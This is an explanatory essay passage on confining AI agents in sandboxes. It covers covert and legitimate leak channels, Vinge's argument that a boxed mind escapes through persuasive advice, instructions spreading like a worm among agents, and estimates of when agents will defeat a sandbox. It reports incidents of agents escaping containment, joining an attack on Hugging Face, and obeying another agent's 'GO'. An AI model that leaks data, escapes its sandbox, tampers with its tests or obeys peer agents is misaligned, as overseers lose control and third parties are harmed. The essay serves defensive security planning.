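Lampson distinguished leaks from bad work. Bad work leaves the customer with incorrect results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He also accepted that a program that needs a forbidden connection may fail under confinement, as long as it can't leak.

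Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The program could remember the data until its owner next used it, save the data in a file the owner can read, or send a message. Others are harder to spot. The program could encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program notices the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

- A storage channel is anything the confined program can write to and an unconfined program can read.
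- A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- A covert channel is a side effect that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the computer.

The company could close an example of each, but it would lose something every time:

| Channel | Example at the company | How to close it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A package cache that all the agents can write to | Give each agent a private cache | Some time, since agents repeat one another's downloads |
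| Legitimate | The finished fix | Let out nothing except "passed" or "failed" | The fix |
| Covert | The moment at which a fix arrives | Release all results at a fixed hour | Prompt results |

Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it. Lampson considered this rule quite impractical, because even opening a file means calling the operating system. His replacement rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts not to leak, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

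Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes through the bill and the covert channels. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity until its behaviour matched a fixed pattern. A message carries no information if its recipient already knows the contents. But the customer can't decide the contents of a bug fix in advance, because a company that already knew the fix wouldn't need the agent.

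If the customer can accept a small leak, it is easier to limit how much a channel can carry than to close it. An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A bill in whole cents up to $1,000 has 100,000 values, or almost 17 bits, so a program could send a 128-bit key in eight bills. If every bill had to be a multiple of $100, it would need 39 bills. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, which makes it harder to spread a secret over many bills.

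Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, a covert channel can carry information reliably however small the program's effect on the computer is, provided it isn't zero. If an observer guesses each bit correctly with probability ½ + δ, the channel can carry about 2δ²/ln 2 bits per signal for small δ. An observer who is right 51% of the time gets about 0.0003 bits per signal, so at one signal per second the 128-bit key would take at least five days. At that rate, an agent whose virtual machine lasts an hour could send about one bit. The signal also needs a receiver, such as a stranger's program on the same rented computer.

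The computer scientist Steven Lipner responded to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity. Lipner wasn't sure this was possible, because users can also sense time passing outside the system.

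The legitimate channel is probably the bigger problem for an AI agent. A proposed change to a program can carry thousands of bits, compared with a few for a bill, and the company wants the agent to choose most of those thousands.

### Advice from a faster mind

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement is intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could find "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. They would escape through the link they were allowed to use, because the masters themselves would carry out the advice.

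The argument depends on the prisoner's speed, on continued conversation, and on keepers who act on what they hear. At Vinge's ratio, a keeper who takes a minute to reply gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next message. But this also means the prisoner gets only about five replies to learn from in ten years of its own time, which is five minutes for the keepers. Keepers who put each question to a fresh copy would remove even that feedback.

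The people running an isolated agent could also refuse to act on any answer they can't check by other means. This would work well for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify, but less well for a bug fix, which can pass every test and still contain a hidden defect. If they never acted on any answer, they would be safe from bad advice but would have no reason to keep the agent.

Vinge also assumed that the prisoner understands the keepers well enough to know what would persuade them. A human prisoner does, and a language model trained on human writing may. But a system that had never encountered anything about people wouldn't necessarily gain that understanding from extra thinking time.

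The argument is a thought experiment, so its conclusion is only as reliable as the intuition that such a prisoner would succeed. In a few experiments from 2002 onwards, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some volunteers to release him. However, he kept the conversations secret, and a few games with volunteers are weak evidence about trained keepers or real systems.

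### Isolation as a partial safeguard

Isolation can be worthwhile even if a sufficiently capable system would eventually get around it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "oracle", an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

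Both parts of that conclusion seem right. An oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" can't smuggle out a program or a long argument in one answer, but a false "yes" can still do harm if the question was whether a drug is safe. The company's agents would be close to oracles if they worked offline and returned only proposed changes, but their answers would be programs, which take effect as soon as the company releases them.

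The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Developers would first create a powerful AI inside a simulated world sealed off from the real one, then study its behaviour before deciding whether to let it out. Chalmers recognised that a perfect seal would be pointless, because a system must affect people in some way to be useful to them. They must at least be able to observe it, and what they see might influence them.

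In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked what a container would need to let people test a system as capable as a human without knowing its goals. They worried that the system might tamper with its tests, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. The container therefore has to protect the tests and the operators as well as the outside world. A sandbox that kept an agent off the internet but let it edit its own test results would not meet this standard.

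In each case, isolation helps partly by giving people time. If a sealed test reveals dangerous behaviour, people can respond before the system is connected to anything, even if the seal wouldn't have held for years. But the system may behave differently once it is connected, so passing a sealed test is weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger.

### What no checker can decide for every program

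*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses a result from the theory of computation to argue against perfect containment. Its central theorem concerns a hypothetical checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running that program on that input would cause harm. The proof shows that this checker can't exist:

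1. Suppose that it does exist.
2. Take any harmless program T and any input, and build a new program that first runs T on that input and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T eventually stops. If T runs forever, the program never reaches its harmful part.
4. By checking the new program for harm, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the harm checker can't exist either.

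The proof is sound, but the paper's title overstates the theorem. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that adds two numbers, prints the result and stops is easy to analyse.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. This could be a serious problem for a company that runs agents, since useful programs are often hard to prove safe.

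Time limits also help, because the proof relies on programs that may run forever. If the company stops every run after a million steps, a checker could simulate those steps in isolation to find out whether the constructed program reaches its harmful part. This would take about as long as running the program.

A sandbox can block an action without predicting what a program will do. If a computer has no network device, no program on it can send a network request, whether or not anyone understands the program. Lampson had this kind of confinement in mind, since he wanted to make any program unable to leak information and accepted that some would stop working. The theorem would apply only if the sandbox had to let every harmless program run unrestricted and stop every harmful one.

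"Causes harm" is also a much broader condition than "sends a network request". A sandbox can limit requests, files and running time, but it can't stop someone from misusing an answer after reading it. Outputs will still need some checking, and the theorem means that no automated checker can judge every possible program correctly. The known misses by Claude Code's checker have more ordinary causes, such as misjudging what the user authorised.

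### What a sealed computation cannot learn

David Dalrymple (davidad) argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that isolation can be very strong when the goal is to keep outside information from reaching a program. A program has no instruments for measuring its surroundings, and if it is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, it depends only on those inputs. Keeping a computer from leaking any information to outsiders is nearly impossible, because it gives off heat, sound and magnetic fields, which they can measure with any physical instrument.

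Suppose two computers, one in London and one in Tokyo, run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. If both run it correctly, every step is identical, so no step can depend on which city the computer is in. Even a more intelligent program couldn't work out which city it was running in, because nothing available to it would differ between the two.

Davidad's first condition is that the sandbox must exclude every outside source of variation, such as clocks, networks and random numbers, and its memory must correct errors. His second is that the inputs must contain no data specific to our world. He tests this by asking whether the same inputs would be just as likely in a universe where silicon-based octopuses had built the AI and atoms followed the outdated Bohr model. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself passes, and one that learns from a simulator of simple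 moving objects with random shapes more or less passes.

Under these conditions, the program can't learn particular facts about human psychology or viruses, however capable it becomes. At most, davidad suggests, it could infer that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and he isn't sure it could infer even that.

Readers of the post objected that a program could narrow down what kind of computer it is running on from details such as how the computer rounds numbers. When a program adds up a long list, for example, the rounding may reveal how the processor divided the work. Davidad replied that many of these conventions would probably be common among alien computers too, and that developers should remove those that vary between manufacturers. This seems a reasonable answer if the worry is about biology, but it is less reassuring if knowledge of the processor could help a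 program find a flaw in it.

Another objection concerned hardware faults. Davidad cited memory error rates of 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours, and a training time of one to three million device-hours for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That works out to 0.0002 to 0.06 errors in the whole training run. A run 100 times as long could have up to six. A follow-up post, *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), argues that such errors wouldn't help the program, because they are random and nobody can learn anything from random data. The post puts the chance of a leak into the sandbox at zero.

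Zero is too strong a claim, because a program might be able to cause some errors itself. A known hardware weakness allows repeated writes to memory to change data stored nearby. One commenter suggested that a program could use such errors as a crude clock, though he did not claim that this would work. With a clock, the computation would no longer be deterministic, so the argument would not apply. The mathematical guarantee is exact, but it applies only if the computer meets its conditions, which is an engineering question.

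Davidad expects determinism to cause almost no slowdown if developers plan for it, whereas Lipner expected closing covert channels to carry a large performance penalty. Both may be right, because Lipner was concerned with information leaving the program and davidad only with information entering it. The virtual clock that Lipner doubted is also more plausible for a sealed program, which has no outside source of time to compare it with.

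Today's language models don't meet the condition on data. Their developers train them on internet text, which contains a lot of information about human psychology and biology, and davidad names such datasets as examples of careless data. Sealing a trained model leaves what it has already learned in place and can at most stop it from learning new facts, such as today's date or the password to the customer database.

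The bug-fixing company could get that much by running a model on its own hardware with a simulated clock and a fixed sequence of pseudo-random numbers. The agent could still fix a bug that appears only on the last day of the month, because staff could set the simulated clock to that day. It would know nothing about its surroundings except what it could learn from its training, the code and the bug report. Engineers could also rerun a suspicious session exactly. But davidad's argument doesn't cover the output, and he warns that a program can influence people through any output they read.

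Each added connection replaces part of a guarantee with trust in something else:

| System | What its design can guarantee | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed, deterministic computation without data about the world | It can't learn particular facts about the outside | The hardware, and their own judgement of the output |
| An offline agent with a trained model and private code | It can't send data over a network | The same, plus whatever the model learned in training |
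| An agent with an allowlist | It can contact only the listed destinations | Also every service on the list |
| An agent that exchanges messages with strangers | Messages travel only by the chosen routes | Also whoever or whatever judges the messages |

These guarantees depend on the system being built correctly. The strongest guarantee applies to a system that has no information about the world and no connection to it, but that system also has the fewest uses.

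### Agents that stay inside and pass messages on

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, sympathised both with the view that AI companies just need better sandboxes and with the view that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent. He thought the companies had contained their agents so badly that no one could tell from the 2026 incidents whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame.

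In his view, even a well-built sandbox would leave a problem, because agents need information to be useful. He compared the sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but somebody still has to inspect it. Agents exchange too much data for people to read, so a company that doesn't trust its agents would have to rely on another AI model to contain them, probably one that is cheaper and less capable than the agents themselves.

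Green's objection is a good argument against using a model as the only guard, but it applies mainly to free text, code and other content that a simple rule can't assess. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that a message contains one of ten permitted codes, or goes only to a particular person, without understanding the message.

Green was most worried about planted instructions that spread like a worm among agents that never leave their sandboxes. Separate sandboxes wouldn't stop instructions from spreading through email or shared documents. He expected this to happen even to Muse, Meta's personal agent, although it runs in a container, keeps passwords away from the model, and has components outside the sandbox judge each action. To show how readily agents obey one another, he cited an OpenAI agent that had called an attack "clearly unethical" but joined in after another agent posted "GO"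 and a six-minute deadline.

In a simple model of how such a message spreads, each agent that follows the instruction passes it to m others, and each recipient follows it with probability q. Each agent that follows it therefore leads mq others to do the same, on average. The message tends to die out if mq is below 1 and can spread rapidly if mq is above 1. With 50 recipients per agent, the threshold is a success rate of 2%. At the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured for prompt injection, each agent would have to reach more than 1,100 others for the message to spread.

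That is some reassurance, but agents may trust a colleague's agent more than a stranger's web page. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models can spread instructions of this kind, and says nobody has yet seen such an attack outside tests.

Several security specialists blame the July 2026 breakout mainly on a poorly built sandbox. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thought that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable tools, and that the breakout surprised only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Jason Keirstead asked in The Stack why OpenAI hadn't made outgoing traffic impossible. The chief executive of Coder claimed in TechRadar that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome, though he has a commercial interest in that view.

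They are probably right about that incident, since agents without any outgoing traffic couldn't have reached Hugging Face.

Complete isolation doesn't work as well for agents whose job is to exchange messages. Meta could seal Muse completely, but then Muse couldn't read or answer its user's email. A sandbox built to Lampson's standard would have to confine everyone who receives a message from Muse, or the sender would have to trust them all.

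The bug-fixing company is in a better position because its agents have no connection to one another and staff read every reply before it goes out. But some customers may use their own agents to file bug reports and act on the replies. An instruction planted with one customer could then reach another through the support desk, unless the employee reviewing the reply notices it.

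## Estimating how long a sandbox will hold

A computer without a network device still won't be able to send a network request in ten years. Most of the company's other limits rely on software that surely has undiscovered flaws, so they hold only until an agent can find one. Calling such a sandbox "secure" leaves open which models it is secure against and for how long. The company can instead set a date by which somebody must reassess it, based on how quickly models are improving.

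### Measuring a model in human hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, meaning the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed in half its attempts at tasks of that length.

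The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, which is usually several times less. They apply only to tasks similar to those measured. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen than for software tasks. To estimate how long a sandbox will hold, the company therefore needs measurements from tasks that resemble breaking out of one.

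The closest estimates are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which measures time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

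AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its ability exceeds what the tasks can measure by an unknown amount. AISI also caps how much text a model can process per attempt, so its results understate what the model could do with a higher cap.

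METR's time horizons for software tasks have grown at about the same pace. AISI calculates that they have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. METR's tasks also limit how long a horizon it can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The choice of method matters more near a ceiling. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a difference of more than three months over three doublings. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

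Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. This weakness probably won't protect a sandbox for long, because an agent can easily check whether it has got out.

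### Networks that fell sooner than expected

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The 2026 results include those in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Range | Reported | Result |
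|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete it |
| The Last Ones | May | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | The newer Mythos Preview completes it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solve it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

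AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the test, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50.

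The test was easier than a real attack, partly because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and its software lacked the latest security updates (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI considers the results a minimum, since bigger budgets or better tools might improve them.

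The failed forecast matters more than the details of the network to someone who has to choose a date. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them during the year. Other specialists have also underestimated progress. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

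### A date for an invented sandbox

Suppose a skilled person would need 160 hours to defeat the company's sandbox, and the agents' model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours on similar tasks. The horizon has to double three times to reach 160 hours. If W is the work needed to defeat the sandbox, H the current horizon and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(W/H)

With three doublings, that comes to 24 months if each takes eight months, about 14 if each takes 4.7, and 12 if each takes four. The answer also depends on the 160 hours:

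| Work to defeat the sandbox | Doublings left | At 8 months each | At 4.7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0 | Now | Now | Now |
| 40 hours | 1 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 160 hours | 3 | 24 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 640 hours | 5 | 40 months | 24 months | 20 months |

Making the sandbox four times as hard to defeat gains the company only two doublings, or eight months at the fastest of these rates.

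Even 12 months is too long to wait, because the agent would by then succeed in half of its attempts, and the risk starts much earlier. If the model's 80% horizon is four hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, then on a curve like METR's its odds of success are 4 to 1 on a four-hour task, 1 to 1 on a 20-hour task and 1 to 4 on a 100-hour task. On a 160-hour task they are about 1 to 6, or a 14% chance per attempt. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls on longer ones. But nobody can assume that the chance is zero just because the 50% horizon is below 160 hours.

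It would be reasonable to halve the shortest estimate and reassess after six months. That leaves room for the 160 hours to be too high by a factor of almost three. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. Engadget reports that the agency advises treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which in effect sets an outer limit on how long an estimate can be used.

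The trend describes the best models available, but the company only has to contain the model it runs. If it keeps the same model for a year, it doesn't face that year's three doublings. Running a model behind the frontier also gives the company more time. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

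The risk can still grow if you keep using an old model, because people publish new flaws in the software around it. A stranger could also use a newer model to work out an attack and put the instructions in a bug report, so the older model would only have to follow them.

### Why the estimate can be badly wrong

The 160 hours is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody knows the true value. The company could hire a specialist to attack the sandbox for 40 hours. If the specialist failed, the company would know that this specialist needed more than 40 hours, but another specialist might know of a flaw that takes an afternoon to exploit.

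Human estimates of difficulty may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups hacking challenges on real software and hardware into four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of those three levels. Neither model solved any at the top level, so the ratings have some predictive value, but a boundary that people rate as hard may be no harder for a model than one they rate as medium.

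A misconfiguration can reduce the 160 hours to almost nothing. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Specialists spent five months on that test network, so a software company that sets up its sandbox in a week can make the same mistake.

Two tests have examined sandboxes directly. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container tests. Models often escaped by exploiting common misconfigurations, but they did not escape in the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an expert one to two hours. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which an agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, by the security company's count,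 but no agent escaped a simpler one built for security.

One to two hours is much shorter than the tasks of eight hours or more that Mythos Preview solves every time, so a company with a strong model shouldn't assume its sandbox will hold because the hardest AISI scenarios did. The bug-fixing company planned to use the simpler kind of virtual machine, for which the result is more encouraging.

The model's current horizon is also uncertain. The estimate of roughly 12 hours that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which is wider than the whole gap in the example. If the company's model had a horizon of 66 hours instead of 20, the company would have about five months, not 12, at a doubling time of four months.

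The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the assumption fits fairly well outside the range of roughly 2 to 30 minutes, so it may be acceptable between 20 and 160 hours if the pattern continues beyond the tasks measured so far.

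The rate of progress could also change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models on a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, from a doubling time of four months, the company's 12 months would shrink to a little over six.

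Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him on the first point. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. That is still much lower than the benchmark horizons suggest.

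Breaking out of a sandbox seems closer to a benchmark task than to research at OpenAI, because the goal is clear, feedback comes quickly, and the agent doesn't need to know what a colleague would consider a good result. Naam's objection is therefore a weak reason to expect a sandbox to hold for longer, though it is a good reason not to expect agents to take over whole jobs as soon as benchmarks suggest. The objection might apply better to an agent that also has to avoid alarms and defenders, which takes more judgement.

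### Seven hundred attempts

An agent that usually fails may still succeed if it tries often enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each of 700 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and 69 attempts are enough for a 50% chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of the same model attack the same sandbox with much the same knowledge. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has a flaw this model can use, and that every attempt succeeds if the flaw exists and none succeeds if it doesn't. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 700 succeeds is also 1%. A 1% chance per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from a 1% to a 99.9% chance of at least one success, depending on how correlated the attempts are.

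METR's data are somewhere in between. Of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all six runs about 94% of the time, so GPT-5 might have completed some of the tasks it always failed if it had been given a few hundred attempts.

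Agents can also make one another's attempts more likely to succeed. Agents that share messages can continue from where the last one stopped instead of starting from nothing, and one that gets out may leave its escape route open for others. In that case, 700 attempts behave more like one very long attempt. AISI found that models do better on its ranges with larger budgets, and expects them to keep improving beyond the largest budget it tried.

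The company can't calculate where in this range it falls, but it can influence its position. Fresh virtual machines and separate storage stop agents from building on one another's progress. Varied escape tests are also more informative than 700 repetitions of one prompt, which may all fail for the same reason.

### The case for the defender

The company and its suppliers can use the same models that attackers use to find and repair flaws in a sandbox, which may push the 160 hours up while the time horizon grows. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that capable models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks.

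There is good evidence that recent models help defenders find flaws. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in doing so. Trail of Bits ran its test as part of Patch the Planet, a project with OpenAI that helps open-source maintainers strengthen their software, and reported the unrepaired flaws it found.

The evidence that fixes keep up is much weaker. Some of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test had already been fixed, but the fixes hadn't reached the test computer, even after its owner installed every update offered. A defender also has to find nearly all the usable flaws, while an agent needs only enough for one way out. If a sandbox has 20 such flaws and the defender has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is only 12%. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, doubts that using AI to counter AI attacks will be enough,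 and argues that it prolongs the problem at rising cost.

Simpler boundaries improve those odds. With three flaws instead of 20, the chance that the defender finds them all rises to 73%. The virtual machine that held in the Trail of Bits test is an example, although the company tried only one virtual machine product and thought the agent might have succeeded with more time. Developers can also simplify a boundary after testing it. In the comments on Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a reader relayed a maintainer's view that one flawed feature served only versions of Windows from the early 2000s and should be retired. Few users would miss it, but removing features that people still need would make the agents less useful.

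The other argument for the defender is that a model able to escape may not be inclined to try. Zero Energy, SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test all instructed the models to attack, so they measure what a model can do when told to, not how often it would try while fixing a bug. Suppose the company runs 10,000 bug fixes a year, one in a thousand includes an escape attempt, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The yearly chance of an escape is then under 10%, rather than 99.9%.

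In known incidents, models have sometimes gone beyond their task without being told to, but the figures come mostly from hacking tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen during bug fixing. Even an agent that rarely does this on its own could harm the company by following an instruction planted in a bug report.

The company has the most direct control over simplicity, since it can remove features and connections itself. Better repairs depend partly on suppliers, and inclination depends on the model and on whoever writes to it. None of these arguments justifies skipping the reassessment, but a company that has simplified its sandbox and installs repairs quickly could reasonably keep the six-month date instead of moving it earlier.

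### When to bring the date forward

The company should decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a reassessment. If the agents can keep running, people will postpone the reassessment whenever they are busy. A better default is to cut off the agents' outside connections until someone has repeated the tests and set a new date.

The clearest reason to reassess immediately is a new model, because ability can jump between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. OpenAI revised its view of Astra's hacking ability after a few days of tests. An update under the same name also calls for reassessment, since the version of Mythos Preview that first completed Cooling Tower was newer than the one AISI originally tested. The company should therefore keep its agents on one exact version and test the next before switching.

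Adding a connection changes the sandbox, so the old estimate of how long it will hold no longer applies. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after agents misused internet access in its hacking tests, AISI tightened that access and also reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The bug-fixing company would have reason to reassess even if it added only a second package server.

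More agents make more escape attempts. If the company goes from 10 agents to 100, and attempts are rare and roughly independent, the chance of an escape in any month rises almost tenfold even if the model doesn't improve. Longer runs and larger budgets have a similar effect. The company should record the number of agents and the length of their runs beside the date, and reassess if either doubles.

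When someone publishes a flaw in part of the sandbox, the work needed to defeat that part may fall from weeks to hours, and it stays that low until the company installs the repair. A delay can therefore use up all the time the sandbox was expected to keep holding. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. If no repair is available yet, the company can switch off the affected feature or stop the agents until one is.
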